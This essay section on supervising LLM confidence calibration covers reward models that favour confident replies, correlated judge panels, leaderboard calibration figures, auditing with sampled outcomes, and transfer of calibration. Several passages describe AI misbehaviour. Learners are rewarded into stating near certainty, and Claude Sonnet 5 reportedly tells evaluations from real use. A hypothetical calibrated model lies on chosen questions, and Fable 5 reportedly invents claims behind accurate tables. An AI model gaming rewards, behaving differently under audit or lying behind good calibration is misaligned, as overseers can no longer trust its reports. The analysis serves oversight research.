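A judge can systematically favor confident replies. Chatbot developers often train a reward model on people's choices between replies, so that it gives higher scores to replies people would prefer. They then use those scores as the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took two copies of a reply, attached a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other, and compared the rewards. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the reply.

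To see what this does in training, Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with an ordinary reward model. In one version, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked the learner to state its confidence, so the reward model's input included it. The table shows the results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the learner answered without reasoning first. If the learner was never underconfident, the last column equals its average confidence.

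| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 | 92.6% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 | 93.7% |
| Confidence visible to the reward model | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 | 99.7% |
| The same, with a retrained reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 | 89.1% |
| The same, with an adjusted reward | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 | 81.6% |

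Ordinary RLHF barely changed the learner's confidence, and its ECE fell because it answered more questions correctly. When the reward model's input included the stated confidence, the learner came to state near certainty almost every time, and its confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. This also happened across Llama3-8B's six tests, with and without reasoning. ECE rose in only nine of the twelve cases, but accuracy plus ECE rose in all twelve, to between 96% and 100%. In the other three, accuracy rose enough to offset the rise in confidence.

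Leng and colleagues tried two remedies, neither of which needs true outcomes. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on replies that people chose and low confidence on replies that they rejected. The other removes the stated confidence before scoring a reply, compares the score *r* with a running average *m* of recent scores, and then uses the reward

$$R = r + 2(r - m)(C - 0.5),$$

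where *C* is the stated confidence. High confidence now earns a bonus on replies that score above average and a penalty on the rest.

Both remedies lowered ECE, mostly by making the learner less confident overall. Both raised AUROC above its pre-RLHF value on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but neither did on CommonsenseQA. The second remedy has the same flaw as the simpler reward in SaySelf, since a learner whose expected score is above average maximizes its reward by stating 100% confidence, however uncertain it is. Both remedies also tie confidence to the reward model's score for a reply or to people's preferences, which may be only weakly related to whether the reply is correct.

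These results come from fairly small models from 2024, and the confidence scores that Leng and colleagues attached were artificial. The wider problem of judges rewarding style persists in more recent work. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study of judges that score each step of a solution. When the study's researchers rephrased the learner's answers after training, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared. The wording of an answer can therefore earn a large part of the reward, though the study doesn't show that such judges prefer confident wording.

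### The same judge with a stronger learner

A judge's error rates also depend on which model wrote the answers and how hard the problems are. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), the source of Gupta and Joshi's example, the judge caught 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A stronger model's mistakes are presumably harder to spot because its reasoning is more convincing. The judge also wrongly rejected 49% of the right answers on the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

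The effect on a learner's confidence could be severe. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers with both models, and its errors are otherwise random. With the weaker model, it accepts 32% of wrong answers, so a learner trained to predict its verdicts would give confidences from 32% to 90%, depending on how likely each answer was to be right. With the stronger model, the judge accepts 83% of wrong answers, so the confidences would range only from 83% to 90%. The learner would express high confidence in every answer, which would barely help a reader tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

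Approval from such a judge is also weak evidence that an answer is right. If the weaker model is right 50% of the time, the judge's approval raises the chance that the model's answer is right to 74%. If the stronger model is right 80% of the time, approval raises the chance only to 81%. These figures compare different answering models, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured whether a judge gets worse in the same way as a single learner improves during reinforcement learning.

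### Why more judges may not help

A poor judge can be supplemented with others, since averaging removes errors that differ from judge to judge. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine language models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer.

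The judges tended to be wrong about the same items, with an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of two judges. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes. For *k* judges with average correlation *φ*,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli found similar values on two other sets of sentences and on a task where judges chose the better of two replies.

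The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. On the two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they could use the correct answers.

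Part of the correlation may come from the test. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and judges that reject a debatable majority view will all be marked wrong on the same items. But Kohli estimates that differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, account for only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main test.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. If their errors were independent, a unanimous verdict would be right more than 99.9% of the time. A learner that used the share of votes as its target would report 100% confidence in these verdicts when only 91% was justified. A record of true outcomes could correct that figure, but the votes alone can't distinguish the 29 unanimous mistakes from the 290 correct verdicts.

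## Supervising confidence when the supervisor knows less than the model

A supervisor who knows less than the model can often rely only on the model's stated confidence and the verdicts of judges, who may all make the same mistakes. This matters because released models do not always state their confidence accurately.

### How well released models state their confidence

The best-known calibration figures come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025. Models state their confidence in each answer, and the answers are grouped into bins by confidence. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test reports the root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. This error is never smaller than the expected calibration error (ECE)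 and gives more weight to large gaps. When the test was released, models answered less than 10% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80 points.

The table shows selected results from 1 May 2026, as listed in *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column gives the sum of accuracy and calibration error, which, as with ECE, is an upper limit on a model's average confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Average confidence at most |
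|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 84% |

The better models have lower calibration errors mainly because they are right more often. The last column gives no evidence that they are also less confident. By late November 2026, the top entry on the leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The second had an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20, so its average confidence was at most 67%. That is real progress, because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has almost the same accuracy and an error of 51. Anthropic's newer Sonnet 5.5 is listed with an accuracy of 46.1% and no calibration error.

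This test probably makes models look worse than they are in ordinary use. Its makers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, and even a calibrated model will seem overconfident on questions chosen because similar models got them wrong. Some of the official answers are also mistaken. *Humanity's Last Exam* cites an investigation by the research organization FutureHouse, which suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

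*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from testing 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random with 25% confidence, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

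A human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The researchers take the near tie as a sign that the best models can match people at this task, but the volunteer got fewer questions right, 70.5% against Gemini 3.1 Pro's 82.7%. Stating those accuracies as the confidence on every question would score 0.208 for the volunteer and 0.143 for Gemini. Compared with that baseline, the volunteer's actual confidence ratings halved the error, while Gemini's reduced it by 28%. The volunteer had a much better idea than Gemini of which answers to doubt, though one volunteer is weak evidence about people in general.

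Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ties for the best score on one test but is badly overconfident on another. Its calibration error of 51 points on Humanity's Last Exam implies a Brier score of at least 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always giving 50% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.027 on the chemistry questions that Zhang and colleagues used, but a calibration error of 46 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

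The same stated confidence can also correspond to different accuracy in different models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models read values off charts and answer simple questions about them, with 102 answers per model. GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was 97.9%, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as confident, at 97.8%, but was right only 84.3% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 matched GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy with an average confidence of 89.3%, so it was underconfident.

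Most of these models are at least a generation behind the strongest ones of December 2026. Even for a current model, a published calibration figure would be weak evidence of how well calibrated the model is on a supervisor's own questions. To measure that, the supervisor needs outcomes for those questions.

### When the supervisor can check outcomes at once

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A supervisor who can't write a program can still run it on test cases, and one who can't solve an equation can substitute a proposed solution back in. In these cases the model's greater knowledge hardly matters, because the supervisor can train the model's confidence on the results of the checks.

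Training on the results of a check calibrates a model's confidence only for what the check covers. If 95% of programs pass their tests but only 80% meet the user's actual needs, a model trained on test results will learn to report 95% confidence. That is 15 points too high as an estimate of whether a program meets the user's needs, even though every test result was accurate.

Stated confidence is most useful when checking an answer before using it is slow or expensive, but the supervisor has fewer outcomes to train on in those cases.

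### When outcomes arrive late or only for a sample

Suppose a model makes thousands of claims with 80% confidence and the supervisor can pay experts to check some of them. If the supervisor picks *n* claims at random and the true rate of correct claims is *p*, the measured rate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a rate near 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 checked claims and 2 points with 400. If a model assigns 80% confidence to 100 claims and 70 are right, it is almost certainly overconfident, because the shortfall is two and a half standard errors. If 76 are right, the shortfall could easily be luck, and the supervisor would need to check about 400 claims to tell.

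Claims made with higher confidence take more checking to verify. To show with 95% confidence that claims made at 99% confidence are right at least 99% of the time, a supervisor has to check about 300 of them and find no errors. For claims made at 99.9%, it takes about 3,000.

The supervisor can avoid checking every confidence level separately by fitting the two-parameter line in log odds that researchers use for human forecasters. Suppose an audit finds that 70 of 100 claims made at 80% confidence are right, and 85 of 100 made at 95%. In log odds, the stated values are 1.39 and 2.94, and the observed ones are 0.85 and 1.73. The line through these points has a slope *γ* of 0.57 and a *δ* of 1.06. It maps a stated 90% to 79%, with a standard error of about three points, even though the audit contained no claims at 90%.

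The line is much less reliable outside the range of the audit. It turns 99% into 94%, but a shift of one standard error either way gives a range of 89% to 96%. It also assumes that the relationship stays straight there, which the audit did not test. With real data at many levels, the supervisor would find the two parameters that make the observed outcomes most likely and hold back some checked claims to see whether the corrected figures fit them.

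*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) reports a field test of Jev, a model that sorted the messages into 77 categories. A one-parameter correction fitted to 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third. Jev was right 97.5% of the time when its confidence was 1.0, but only 44% of the time when its confidence was between 0.6 and 0.7. In the log-odds formula, a slope alone keeps every forecast on the same side of 50%, so correcting 65% to 44% also requires the second parameter, a shift. This is a company's own test and covers a single task, but it suggests that even a tiny audit is worthwhile.

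A correction stops holding when the mix of questions changes. Suppose half of the claims made with 80% confidence are about easy cases, where 90% are right, and half are about hard cases, where 50% are right. The audit finds that 70% are right overall, so the supervisor relabels 80% as 70%. If four-fifths of the cases users bring later are hard, only 58% of these claims will be right. If the old and new audits each cover 100 claims, the expected drop is less than two standard errors, so the supervisor could easily miss it. The drop would be hard to miss with 400 claims in each audit.

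A correction can also stop working when the model is replaced. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was worse calibrated than Google's previous generation of models. A supervisor who had fitted a correction to one of the older models and kept it after the upgrade would have been correcting for the older model's errors instead of the new one's.

The sample of settled questions also has to be representative, and it tends not to be when outcomes arrive late. Suppose a model makes 100 forecasts, each giving a 30% chance that something will happen within a year. If the model is calibrated, about 30 of the events will happen, perhaps eight of them in the first three months. A supervisor who scores only the settled questions after three months will find eight events and no non-events, because "no" becomes certain only at the deadline. The model will look far too underconfident.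 The supervisor can avoid this error by waiting until every question from a given period has been settled, but the correction will then be based on older forecasts.

The model may also behave differently during an audit. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though the effects on its behavior had so far been only modest. Auditing a sample of past answers from real use avoids this problem, because the model gave those answers before anyone had decided which ones to check.

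### When outcomes never arrive

People may never learn whether a model's answer to a historical puzzle was right, or whether a policy it advised against would have failed. Supervisors then have to use something other than outcomes.

**Agreement between repeated answers** is the easiest substitute to obtain. If a model gives the same answer in nine of ten attempts, the supervisor treats it as 90% confident. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, agreement sorted answers better than stated confidence did, though they had adjusted both signals to known outcomes. Measuring agreement requires only computing time and works for any question with a short answer.

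But a model can be consistently wrong, and agreement then assigns 100% to its misconceptions too. Training on agreement is also risky, because a model can raise its agreement by answering more consistently without becoming more accurate.

**Several judges** can catch some mistakes that one model makes consistently, if the judges don't share them. Kohli's nine judges often shared mistakes, and together were worth only about two independent votes. Li and Cai prove that disagreements among judges don't reveal an error they all share. In their example with two judges, the same unlabelled data could come from a case where the first judge should get five eighths of the weight or from one where the second should.

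**The pretrained model** is a less obvious reference. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to be a helpful assistant. The first stage often leaves its probabilities for multiple-choice options well calibrated, and the second tends to make them overconfident. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the pretrained model to correct the assistant without an answer key. The method divides the assistant's scores for the options by a constant, the temperature, chosen to bring the assistant's probabilities as close as possible to the pretrained model's. A temperature above 1 flattens the assistant's probabilities.

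This goes wrong when the two models prefer different answers. If the assistant picks B, and the pretrained model gives A a probability of 70% and B 15%, the 15% doesn't show how often the better-trained assistant is right. Fitting the temperature on questions like this raises it and makes the assistant underconfident. Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where the models agree. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct on the general-knowledge test MMLU, this reduced the average ECE from 23.7% to 8.6%, slightly better than the 9.8% from a temperature fitted to correct answers. Using the pretrained Gemma model as the reference for GPT-4o reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

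These are large gains for a method that needs no outcomes. But the assistant still has to state a confidence on questions where it disagrees with the pretrained model, and the temperature is fitted only to questions where they agree, which may be easier. Agreement is also evidence that an answer is right. Suppose the pretrained model gives 60% confidence to each of its answers on 100 questions, and 60 are right. If the assistant gives the same answer on 70 of them, and 55 of those are right, the correct confidence for the shared answers is 79%, so matching the pretrained model's 60% would be too cautious.

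A deeper worry is that a pretrained model learns to predict what people write. Its probabilities may track the truth where people have written mostly correct answers, but there is no obvious reason they should on questions that experts get wrong or haven't yet answered.

The supervisor can also ask for sources rather than a number. Sánchez argues that models should supply a "receipt" for each claim, a trace to the document that supports it. A supervisor who can't judge a conclusion about a company's debts may still be able to check whether the contract contains the clause the model cites. This makes parts of the answer checkable, but the supervisor still has to trust the reasoning that connects them.

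### Does calibration carry over to questions nobody can check?

The most ambitious substitute is to train the model's confidence on questions with known answers and rely on it elsewhere. Experiments on transfer between subjects have had mixed results. In *CritiCal*, training on critiques of factual answers helped on mathematics. Zhang and colleagues found that training on tool use helped on chemistry, but training on chemistry hardly helped on tool use. Neither result explains what the model learns that could transfer.

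In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability that they would give to the correct option. The predictions came from a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal state. They then tested the models on topics left out of training. The models' stated confidence before training had a correlation of 0.04 with their true accuracy, and the probe's predictions after training had a correlation of 0.73. Some of this difference may come from replacing a stated number with a probe.

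They also compared the predictions with the models' consistency, which is 0 if a model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 if it puts all of it on one. A model that gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88, whether or not the favored option is right. Its accuracy by the researchers' measure is 97% if that option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

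On medical questions from new topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It was far too confident on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong answer, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for guessing. On arithmetic, where the new questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence again followed consistency. The further a question was from the training questions, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy.

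Those who expect calibration to carry over can point out that the models learned early in training to report their consistency, which is a useful clue to accuracy. This clue is available on every question, including ones that no supervisor can check, so a model that has learned to detect inconsistency in its answers should be able to do so on those questions too. The gains that Chandak and colleagues got from training on news questions also extended to other benchmarks.

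The case against is that the part that failed to transfer is the one a supervisor most needs, a warning when the model is confidently wrong. Yax and colleagues argue that models can be just as firmly committed to false beliefs as to true ones, in which case the internal signal may look the same for each. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) goes further and describes stated confidence as more generated text, which reflects how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. This objection is strong against a model with no training on outcomes, but weaker against one whose training rewarded accurate confidence, because it has learned something about how often it is right, at least on familiar questions.

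Much of the disagreement is over how often a model's consistent answers are wrong on questions that can't be checked. Suppose 90% of its consistent answers to checkable questions are right, and training teaches it to give such answers 90% confidence. If consistent answers are wrong equally often on other questions, 90% is the right confidence there too. If 40% of them are wrong on questions at the edge of human knowledge, the model will be 30 points overconfident there, and neither its answers nor its confidence will look any different.

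On the evidence so far, models can probably learn to report doubt they already have, including in new subjects, but probably can't learn to discover errors they make without any doubt. However, Yax and colleagues studied only small models that answered factual questions without reasoning first. A model that can work through a problem may catch some of these errors.

A supervisor can test for the problem by holding back some answers it knows. It could train a model's confidence on easy questions and then measure the model's calibration on much harder ones that experts have already settled. If overconfidence grows with difficulty, it would be rash to assume that it stops growing on questions the experts can't answer. Good calibration on the harder questions would be only partly reassuring, since the model may have read the experts' answers in training.

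### What a calibration score leaves out

Foster and Hart's advice to use the Brier score rather than calibration alone matters most to a supervisor who can't check everything. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right. The first assigns 80% confidence to every answer. The second assigns 95% to 800 answers, of which 760 are right, and 20% to the other 200, of which 40 are right. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.07, and the difference is entirely due to refinement.

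A supervisor with time to check 200 of the first model's answers would have to choose them at random and would find about 40 of its 200 errors. With the same amount of time, a supervisor of the second model would check the answers marked 20% and find 160 errors. Rewarding only calibration would not push the first model to become more like the second.

Good calibration also doesn't show that a model is honest. Suppose a model knows the answers to 100 questions, answers 95 truthfully, lies about five, and claims 95% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, and it can choose the five questions where a lie does the most damage. Its refinement score of 0.0475 is worse than the zero it could have achieved, but a supervisor who doesn't know what the model knows would take the five lies for ordinary mistakes.

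An honest model can also be miscalibrated if it sincerely believes false things. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as one part of honesty, alongside asserting only what one believes and not creating false impressions. A confidence figure attached to an answer doesn't cover the rest of the reply. Sánchez describes an incident in which Fable 5 combined accurate tables of numbers with invented claims about what lay behind them, so anyone who checked only the numbers would have found the model reliable.
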